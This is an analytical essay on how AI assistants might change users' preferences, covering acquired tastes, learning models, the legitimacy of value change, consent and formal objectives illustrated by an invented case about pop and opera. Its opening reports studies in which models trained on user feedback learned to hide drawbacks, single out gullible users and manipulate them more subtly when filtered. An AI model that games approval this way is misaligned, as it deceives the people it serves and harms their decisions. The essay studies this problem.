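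One of their settings resembles the problem of acquired tastes. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. But in the therapy setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety training had little effect, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

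For real users, the best evidence is about how people rate such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

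In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". They would have rated the AI's replies well at the time and badly afterwards, so a developer who trained only on the first rating would have rewarded the wrong replies. Sharma and colleagues also allow that many people may simply like to defer to an adviser. Their data show which conversations people approved of, but can't show that training on approval caused the model to behave this way.

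Experiments show that talking to an AI can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. Studies of values have found changes that last for different lengths of time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement persisted for 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of ten minutes or less moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with receiving AI material without a conversation, but the shift had faded by the next task.

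The two results needn't conflict, since one study measured moral judgements that the chatbot had pushed in a particular direction and the other measured general priorities. Even a shift that soon fades could do lasting harm if an assistant learns people's values by chatting with them. It would measure their values just when the conversation had changed their answers most. If its designer had chosen initial reward, it would keep acting on those answers after people had returned to their old priorities.

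## Deciding which experiences a system may offer

An assistant that suggests things to try has more influence over a person than one that only talks. Its suggestions determine much of the evidence that she and the assistant have about what she likes, and some of them will change her tastes. Even if her tastes never changed, whoever chose the suggestions could keep her mistaken about what she likes.

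### Experience that teaches nothing

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know what they are. A provider, such as a shop or a streaming service, decides which combinations of goods she gets. Her enjoyment of each combination is

u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + ε

Here the x's are the amounts of each good, the β's are what a unit of each is really worth to her, α is a baseline she knows, and ε is random variation, such as her mood that day. She notices only the total, u, and estimates the β's from all her past totals by least squares. When a new experience is better or worse than she predicted, she revises her estimates, and the combinations of goods she has had before determine how much each estimate changes.

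Suppose a café serves coffee and cake, and a serving of either is really worth 1 to a customer. She has had each once by itself, the coffee on a bad day and the cake on a good one, so she estimates that coffee is worth 0.8 and cake 1.2. The table shows how her next serving would change these estimates, ignoring random variation.

| Next serving | She expects | She gets | New estimate for coffee | New estimate for cake |
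|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half coffee, half cake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 60% coffee, 40% cake | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Coffee only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Cake only | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

With the equal mix, her two mistakes cancel out, so she gets exactly what she expected and has no reason to revise her expectations. The café could serve her the same plate every day without correcting either mistake. In the second row, the coffee pleasantly surprises her, but she can't tell which item caused the surprise. She attributes some of it to the cake, which she already overrated, and so overrates the cake even more.

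Unlike people in the fruit-buying game, who stayed wrong about fruits they had never tried, the café's customer stays wrong about things she has every day. Della Lena and colleagues prove that she eventually learns her true tastes only if her experience keeps adding information about every good and every combination of goods. She learns fastest by having each good alone, equally often. Her expected total squared error is then σ²n²/t, where n is the number of goods, t is the number of tastings and σ² is the variance of the chance part. With twice as many goods, she needs four times as many tastings to reach the same expected total error.

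A provider would have to know both a person's true tastes and her estimates of them to keep her mistakes exactly as they are. But a provider who knows only her history can still slow her learning by serving more of the combinations she has had most often. Della Lena and colleagues connect this with recommender systems' tendency to over-recommend popular items. A provider who wants her to learn should break up those combinations.

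This is sensible advice for an honest assistant. If the woman has only ever had coffee with cake at a friend's house, she would learn more from a cup by itself at home than from another visit. But the advice depends on her tastes staying fixed, and repeatedly serving her coffee by itself is also likely to give her a taste for it. If her liking changes along the way, her reactions to the early cups no longer reflect her tastes, and the values that best fit her reactions to all the cups may not describe her at any point in her life.

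### What a person can judge without a trial

Some trials are unnecessary because a question would do. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow a distinction from the economics of information to separate three kinds of feature:

- People can state what they want in a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks.
- They can judge an experience feature only from examples.
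- They need technical knowledge to judge a credence feature, and in the original economic theory a buyer can hardly judge one even after using the product.

The price of coffee is a search feature, its bitterness is an experience feature, and its effect on the drinker's heart over thirty years is a credence feature. An agent should therefore ask about search features, show examples of experience features and explain credence features.

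Saracay and colleagues tested this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person answered questions about the same ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and then answered again.

No participant could state a preference on all ten features without help. Over the ten questions, 56% of participants asked for only one kind of help, either examples or an explanation, and 44% asked for both. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

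The sample was small, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. The study also counted any written preference as a success. Someone who writes "V-neck" after seeing some pictures may have recognized what she always liked, or she may have just started to like one of the pictures. She may also have felt that she ought to write something, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison group who answered twice without help. Nobody wore a sweater, so the study can't show whether the preferences lasted.

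Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers, each looking for something a real customer had bought or rated highly. None of the five AI models tested, all older than today's best, led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in fashion, films or books. The models asked many questions, but they rarely offered technical explanations, and their descriptions often repeated what the shopper already knew. When the researchers made one model's descriptions cover every feature in the catalogue, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

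Telling people more can therefore help them a lot, but it can also give them new preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes "triggered" preferences, as when a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that has one. No question could have drawn out that preference beforehand. Advertisements can trigger preferences in the same way, so a benchmark that rewards an agent for doing so needs some way to distinguish helping people from advertising to them.

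*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to help people work out what they want, by showing varied options while their wishes are vague and refining one option once their wishes are clear. In a study with 75 people, the trained models made conversations more satisfying and efficient. The training reward depends on how specific a simulated user's wishes become, which works because each simulated user has hidden wishes for the model to find. With a real person who hasn't yet formed a wish, a model could earn the same reward by steering her towards whichever wish she would settle on fastest.

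### Assisting someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of such help. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. In each round of this model, the person asks for an option, and a robot gives her that option or a different one. She finds out how much she enjoys what she gets, but the robot sees only what she asks for.

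If a person already knows her tastes and only slips now and then, the robot can safely give her whatever she has asked for most often. If she is still learning, this approach may mean she never gets the option she would like best. Suppose her first coffee happens to be bad, so she asks for tea. The tea is as good as she expected, so she keeps asking for it, and neither she nor the robot ever tries coffee again. In simulations, a robot that accounted for her learning first chose options for her to try, then let her choose while it watched, and finally kept to the option it judged best.

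Chan and colleagues also found that people who choose well alone aren't always the easiest to help. A person who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does rather poorly alone, because she keeps abandoning good options after bad luck. But when each result is simply good or bad, the robot can infer from her next request which kind she just got. With the right robot, she can do as well as the best possible learner.

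The robot in this model may replace the tea she asked for with coffee, which few people would tolerate. An assistant that can only make suggestions explores more slowly, but that seems worth accepting to leave the choice to her. The model also assumes fixed tastes, so the worst a trial can do is waste a round. When a trial can give someone a new taste, we also need to ask whether it is an acceptable way to acquire one.

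### What makes a change of taste legitimate

In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) distinguishes three ways values change. A new value can replace an old one, as when someone stops eating meat because she has come to care about animals. A new value can also be added without replacing any. Or an existing value can become more detailed, as when a woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides it also rules out misleading people. A helper can reasonably offer experiences that add values more freely than experiences that replace them. The coffee drinker can still enjoy tea, whereas Ruth lost her pleasure in ordinary wine when she became a wine expert.

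Ammann then asks when a change is legitimate, that is, when it came about in an acceptable way, whatever we think of the result. Ammann proposes judging this by how far the person directed the process and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. The examples all concern jazz. A man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something and listens until he loves it, much as Daniel did with opera. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley a stream of jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

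The first change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to love jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and people can come to use such feeds compulsively. Most of an assistant's suggestions will resemble Finley's case more than the other two.

A designer can check fairly easily whether people are able to stop, but requiring this would exclude some changes that people have good reason to want. Some undertakings are dangerous to abandon halfway, and a person may sensibly commit herself before she starts. Ammann accepts that the test will sometimes forbid a good change, but considers having no test riskier. Ammann also counts obstructing legitimate change as a harm, so an assistant can't avoid the problem by offering only familiar things. If it suggests hobbies to someone based only on what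 he already values, he may never come to value anything new.

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, relies more on measurement. Besides its limits on inner conflict and regret, it restricts how far a system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline, which is how they would have developed under some other policy. If d(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

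d(t) ≤ δ at every step, and d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that someone has to set. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any time. Suppose the woman's rating of coffee rises by half a unit with each of ten cups, and would have stayed at −3 without them. If δ is 1, the system may never offer her a third cup, even if it waits ten years. The second limit has a similar fault. Once she has acquired the taste, it adds 5 to the total at every later step, so over a long enough life a single lasting change would break any budget. Limiting how much her tastes may change from one step to the next would fit the stated aim better.

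Two other constraints are easier to apply to trials. A system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should favour actions that keep their options open. A system that followed both constraints could offer the woman a cup of coffee if it was honest about the caffeine and didn't throw out her tea.

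The two approaches would disagree about some cases. A cult could change its members' preferences slowly enough to stay within a limit on speed, but it would fail Ammann's test. A man who immersed himself in opera because he wanted to would pass that test, though his preferences might change faster than the limit allows.

### Whether a test of process can be neutral

Both proposals are meant to judge how a taste formed without judging the taste itself. Critics can object that the details of any such test reflect a view about which tastes are good.

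The choice of baseline is one example. *Constructive Alignment* allows that the right comparison may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Suppose a music app teaches a child to love Bach. The app has a large influence compared with leaving her alone, but it may have none compared with a good music teacher. We would choose the teacher as the baseline only if we already thought children should learn to love music. Kanwal and Tran describe their constraints as normative choices, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's present course includes addiction or discrimination. For example, if the baseline is a future in which Karim keeps gambling, helping him quit would count as influence.

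Ammann's test has the same difficulty with what counts as directing the process oneself. Anna's parents took her to prayers before dawn throughout her childhood. Her neighbours call that upbringing, and her friends in the capital might call it indoctrination, although both groups agree on what happened.

Sharma and colleagues turned a similar test into written rules for classifying conversations with an AI. Under their rules, someone who changes her position has genuinely learned if she reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. It is also fine for the AI to help her put into words a value she already held. These rules work reasonably well for sorting transcripts, but they rely heavily on how she feels afterwards, and a skilful manipulator would leave her feeling that the new view was her own.

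The objection is right about the hard cases, but people who disagree about opera can still agree that nobody should lie to others about it or drug them into loving it. So a test of process can exclude the worst methods without settling which tastes are good. For cases like Finley's, whoever sets the limits should say what they are and why, so that people with other views can object.

### Terms for making an offer

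As a safeguard, a system can first ask people whether they want to acquire the new taste as well as try the experience, but they may not know what they are agreeing to. Therapy with psychedelic drugs is an extreme case, since preliminary evidence suggests that it can change patients' values and personalities. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* argues that nobody can give informed consent to that part of the treatment, because patients can't know beforehand what it will be like or who they will be afterwards. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. This is a good reply for people who are suffering, but it gives the coffee drinker no reason to accept, because she is content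 as she is, though she also has much less to lose.

Consent is worth less if the system has talked the person into it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave all participants the same recommendation and evidence, but tailored its arguments to the circumstances of some. With tailoring, 59.2% reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% without it. Yet tailoring had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the AI on seven measures, including trust and likeability, so high ratings can't show that a system hasn't influenced people's decisions. Tailoring can also improve an argument, because a person's circumstances are often relevant. A cautious system could make its offer in plain terms first and tailor the details only if the person asked.

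Some people won't want suggestions at all. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Asking each user once whether they welcome suggestions would respect that preference without depriving everyone else of them.

Small steps limit the harm of any one bad offer and give people more chances to refuse, but their total effect can still be large. Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, sent 110 people electronic music every day for 12 weeks, although most of them hadn't known or liked it much before. The listeners became more open to the genre, and their preconceptions about it, including favourable ones, weakened. So, as with the lawyer who moved to a village practice in two stages, the system should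 tell people at the first step where the series usually leads. Some choices, such as adopting a child, can't be tried in small steps.

People who try something should be able to return to their old tastes as well as stop the activity. The woman can stop buying coffee whenever she likes, but if she has come to need it in the morning, stopping will be harder on her than never starting would have been. Before a trial, the system should find out how many people who wanted their old tastes back managed to recover them, and how long it took. During the trial, it should keep the old option available, which might mean leaving Anna's place in the village open while she spends a term in the capital. But only people who regret a change will use a way back, and Bob won't regret his conversion to conspiracy theories once it has happened. A planned break would help a little, especially if he had written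 down before the trial what would make him think it had gone wrong.

Stopping too early leads to the same error as in the fruit-buying game, where people corrected their overestimates but not their underestimates. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) describes this bias in people who avoid a restaurant after a bad meal. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias arises even if people keep trying an option, but do so less often when they think less of it.

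With acquired tastes, the problem is worse, because the first few trials are often bad for everybody. The person and the system could therefore agree in advance on a number of trials, such as ten cups of coffee, and not treat her dislike of the third cup as final. She must still be free to quit at the third cup. Some good tastes will go undiscovered as a result, but holding her to the agreement would mean forcing coffee on someone who had said no. The system can remind her once that early dislike often fades, and then drop the subject. It should also keep to the agreement itself, and not propose another ten cups if she still dislikes coffee after the first ten.

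None of these terms will work well if the provider earns more from one outcome than another. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, a monopolist chooses what the consumer experiences partly to shape what she will pay for later, and may gain by keeping her mistaken. Commercial interest can also help people discover things. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office, which many people bought mainly for Word, and which introduced Excel to customers who had undervalued it. But a provider that profits from an influence has less reason to look for its harms, and will tend to write consent forms and stopping rules that favour continuing.

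Separating the choice of trials from the sale of the product would remove the most direct incentive. Less drastically, an outside auditor could compare what a system recommends with what it would recommend if every option earned the provider the same. The audit would have to cover combinations and sequences as well as single items, since nothing on the café's half-and-half plate is objectionable by itself. Someone would have to pay for this, and a recommender with no commercial interest can still favour particular tastes. Survey respondents who worried about biased AI named governments and religious bodies, as well as companies, as possible sources of bias.

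## One decision judged by each standard

An assistant with no commercial motive still has to decide whether an offer is worth making, and the answer depends on the standard its designer chose. In an invented case, Nadia listens to pop every evening. Her assistant can leave her to it or help her acquire a taste for opera, which she would then listen to every evening instead. With her current taste, she rates a year of pop 6 and a year of opera 2. With the new taste, she would rate pop 3 and opera 8. People acquiring a taste often have to overcome an initial aversion, as Chapman and Gneezy note, so the first year of opera loses a further point. The taste arrives at the end of that year, and the assistant plans over five years. The example assumes for now that the numbers are exact and on a single scale.

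If Nadia's present self rates everything, five years of pop come to 5 × 6 = 30 and five years of opera to 5 × 2 − 1 = 9. If the self she might become rates everything, pop comes to 5 × 3 = 15 and opera to 5 × 8 − 1 = 39. If each self rates only the years she lives through, pop comes to 30, because Nadia's tastes never change. Opera then comes to 2 − 1 = 1 in the first year and 8 in each of the other four, or 33 in all.

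In the table, w is the earlier self's share of the weight.

| Standard | Pop | Opera | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self rates everything | 30 | 9 | Pop |
| Later self rates everything | 15 | 39 | Opera |
| Each year rated by the self living it | 30 | 33 | Opera |
| Every self must agree to a change | no total | no total | Whichever is the default |
| Weighted average, both selves rate both lives | 15 + 15w | 39 − 30w | Opera if w is below about 0.53 |
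| Weighted average, each self rates only lives she leads | 30 | 39 − 30w | Opera if w is below 0.30 |

The year-by-year row extends Bykvist's own-life comparison to tastes that change partway through a life. Bykvist allows in a footnote that such a life can be good even if the person doesn't favour all of it, as long as the parts she favours make up for the rest. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* discusses a similar view, the satisfaction theory, in which only the self living through a period determines how good it is.

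Nadia would be content with either life. If she stays with pop, she will rate it 30 to opera's 9, and if she changes, she will rate opera 39 to pop's 15. Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that asking whether people are better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer when an experience is life-changing, since they might be happy whichever way they chose. Nadia's case raises the same difficulty, even though opera won't transform her life. The limit on regret in *Constructive Alignment* doesn't settle the choice either, because she would regret neither life.

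### Who rates the life she doesn't lead

The two averages differ because the opera-loving Nadia exists only if the assistant helps her acquire the taste. If her low rating of the pop life counts anyway, pop scores 22.5 with equal weights. Under Pettigrew's rule that rating doesn't count, so pop stays at 30 whatever the weights. Opera scores 24 by both methods with equal weights, so it beats pop only if her rating of pop counts.

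Equal weights may be wrong, though, because the earlier taste lasts for only one of the five years. If every year's self counts equally, w is 0.2 and opera scores 33, as in the year-by-year row. Pettigrew also gives weight to past selves. If Nadia had already loved pop for ten years and those years counted too, w would be 11/15, or about 0.73, and pop would win under both averages.

The assistant is also deciding on someone else's behalf. Pettigrew proposes that a government may nudge a person towards a choice only if that choice has the higher weighted total for her both before and after the nudge. In his example, a man rates staying child-free 12 and becoming a parent 8, but would rate parenthood 128 once he had adopted. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood is worth 38, so the nudge passes beforehand. It also passes afterwards. With the same weights, Nadia's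 opera life is worth only 16.5 beforehand, against 30 for pop, so a nudge towards opera fails the test. She would still be glad of the nudge once it had worked, because opera is worth 31.5 when her opera-loving self has three quarters of the weight.

Most people have never thought about how much weight their later selves should get. For them, Pettigrew would require strong evidence that they would choose weights favouring the nudge. He doesn't want a government to choose the weights itself, because it would then be shaping its citizens' aims, and he suggests that the same may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. An assistant that chose Nadia's weights for her would raise the same worry.

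### The same tastes with a different default

The unanimity objective compares every option with what happens if the assistant does nothing. If Nadia would carry on with pop by default, her earlier self objects to opera (9 against 30), so the assistant does nothing.

Suppose instead that Nadia's music service has already enrolled her in the opera programme, and the assistant could cancel it. Cancelling would suit her earlier self, but her later self would object (15 against 39), so the assistant has to let the programme run. Her ratings are the same in both cases, so it seems wrong for an enrolment she may not have noticed to determine what the assistant does.

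Two of the other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare also depend on the default. Natural shifts reward, which uses the tastes she would have had anyway, favours pop by 30 to 9 when pop is the default. When opera is the default, it favours opera by 33 to 18, because her later self now rates the last four years of both lives. Constrained real-time reward also selects the default in each case. A myopic assistant compares only the first year, which favours pop by 6 to 1, so it chooses pop under either default.

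### How firm the answers are

The earlier self prefers pop and the later self prefers opera, no matter how many years are counted. If each year is instead rated by the self living it, the answer is much easier to change. Each row below applies this year-by-year method to the original case with one detail changed.

| Change to the case | Pop | Opera |
|---|---|---|
| Three years instead of five | 18 | 17 |
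| Four years instead of five | 24 | 25 |
| Later rating of opera is 7.2, not 8 | 30 | 29.8 |
| The taste takes two unpleasant years to form | 30 | 26 |
| She has a 60% chance of acquiring the taste | 30 | 29.8 |
| Each year counts 20% less than the one before | 20.2 | 19.9 |

Opera needs at least four years to make up for the poor first one, so a designer who sets the horizon at three years has chosen pop, perhaps without realizing it. The 60% row assumes that if the year of opera fails, Nadia goes back to enjoying pop as much as before. Opera is then the better bet only if her chance of success is above 62.5%.

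The scale is harder to check than the horizon. If we multiply all the later self's ratings by k, the opera life is worth 1 + 32k, which is more than 30 only if k is above about 0.91. Pop therefore wins at five years if the later self's numbers are overstated by a little over 10 per cent. Under Pettigrew's method of matching intervals, Nadia would compare the growth in her liking for opera with her original 4-point gap between pop and opera. Few people could tell whether their liking had grown by 1.5 times that gap or 1.3 times, but the first answer would make her new rating 8, while the second would make it 7.2 and pop would win.

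We could avoid the question by giving each self a scale from 0 to 1. Pop then scores higher than opera, 5 to 3.75, but only because this scale leaves out the fact that Nadia would like opera more than she ever liked pop.

In the discounting row, Nadia cares less about later years. A designer might consider that irrational and correct her figures. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, unless misleading evidence had led them to it. On that approach, if Nadia has thought about it and does discount the future by 20% a year, the assistant should leave her with pop.

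The answers that rely on a single self are firmer mainly because they ignore the other self's ratings, so their firmness is a poor reason to prefer them.

### Adding her wish to like opera

None of these ratings covers whether Nadia wants to become an opera lover. We can require that wish before the assistant sets out to change her taste. *Constructive Alignment* treats meta-preferences similarly, as limits on what a system may do and not as part of the score. Or we can use Nadia's wish only to break ties.

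The next table uses the original numbers, with pop as the default. For the average, both selves rate both lives, and their ratings count equally.

| Standard | Ratings alone | Permission required, but she has no such wish | She has the wish, and it breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Pop | Pop | Pop |
| Later self | Opera | Pop | Opera |
| Year by year | Opera | Pop | Opera |
| Every self must agree | Pop | Pop | Pop |
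| Weighted average | Opera | Pop | Opera |

If Nadia has no wish for her tastes to change, requiring permission changes three of the five answers. If she has that wish, all five stay the same, because permission allows the assistant to act but gives it no reason to. When opera is the default, requiring permission also means that if Nadia doesn't want her tastes to change, the assistant should tell her about the enrolment and offer to cancel it, even though the unanimity objective would let the programme run.

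As a tie-breaker, Nadia's wish changes nothing in the table, because none of the totals are equal. But if the later rating of 8 could be wrong by a point either way, the year-by-year total for opera could be anywhere from 29 to 37, and a sensible designer might treat that as a tie with 30. Her wish would then decide in favour of opera, and without it she would stay with pop. The unanimity objective could also use a tie-breaker if its designer treated disagreement between selves as a tie, but as Carroll and colleagues define it, disagreement means doing nothing.

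The earlier self's row favours pop even when she wishes to become an opera lover, because her ratings of 6 and 2 cover only the music. If they also covered becoming an opera lover, she would have to value that at more than 21 points over the five years to change the result. A designer who adds such points must avoid counting the wish twice, once in the score and again as a tie-breaker.

A wish can also have limits. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to care slightly more about frivolity without giving up his preference for seriousness. Nadia may want to love opera without her rating of pop falling from 6 to 3. If the two changes come together, her wish to love opera isn't permission for both, and the assistant should tell her about the loss before it asks.

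Nadia might also try to commit herself in advance. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food, then later asks it to order some. If Nadia tells the assistant in January to ignore her when she begs for pop in March, someone must already have decided which request it will follow.

### What a specification has to state

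Even a careful choice of standard can fail if the assistant's picture of Nadia is out of date. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, an assistant updates its picture of the user like this:

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × current values

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the assistant updates once a year. When Nadia's taste changes, the assistant's picture of her still puts pop 4 points above opera, although she now puts opera 5 points above pop. After two updates, the picture still puts pop about 0.8 points above opera, and it puts opera first only after the third. Because assistants in this model also anchor people to their past preferences, Nadia might lose some of her new taste in the meantime.

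Before the answer to "What would she prefer if informed?" means anything, a specification has to state:

1. the options, and what happens if the system does nothing
2. what the imagined person learns or tries, and which of her errors the system may correct
3. whose ratings count for which years, and how often the system updates them
4. how much weight each self gets, who sets the weights, and whether a self may rate a life she never leads
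5. what puts different selves' ratings on one scale, and how large an error the answer can survive
6. how many years count, and whether later ones count for less
7. how likely the new taste is to form, how long it takes, and what she loses if it doesn't
8. whether her wishes about her own tastes act as permission, as a tie-breaker or as part of the score, and how she can withdraw them.
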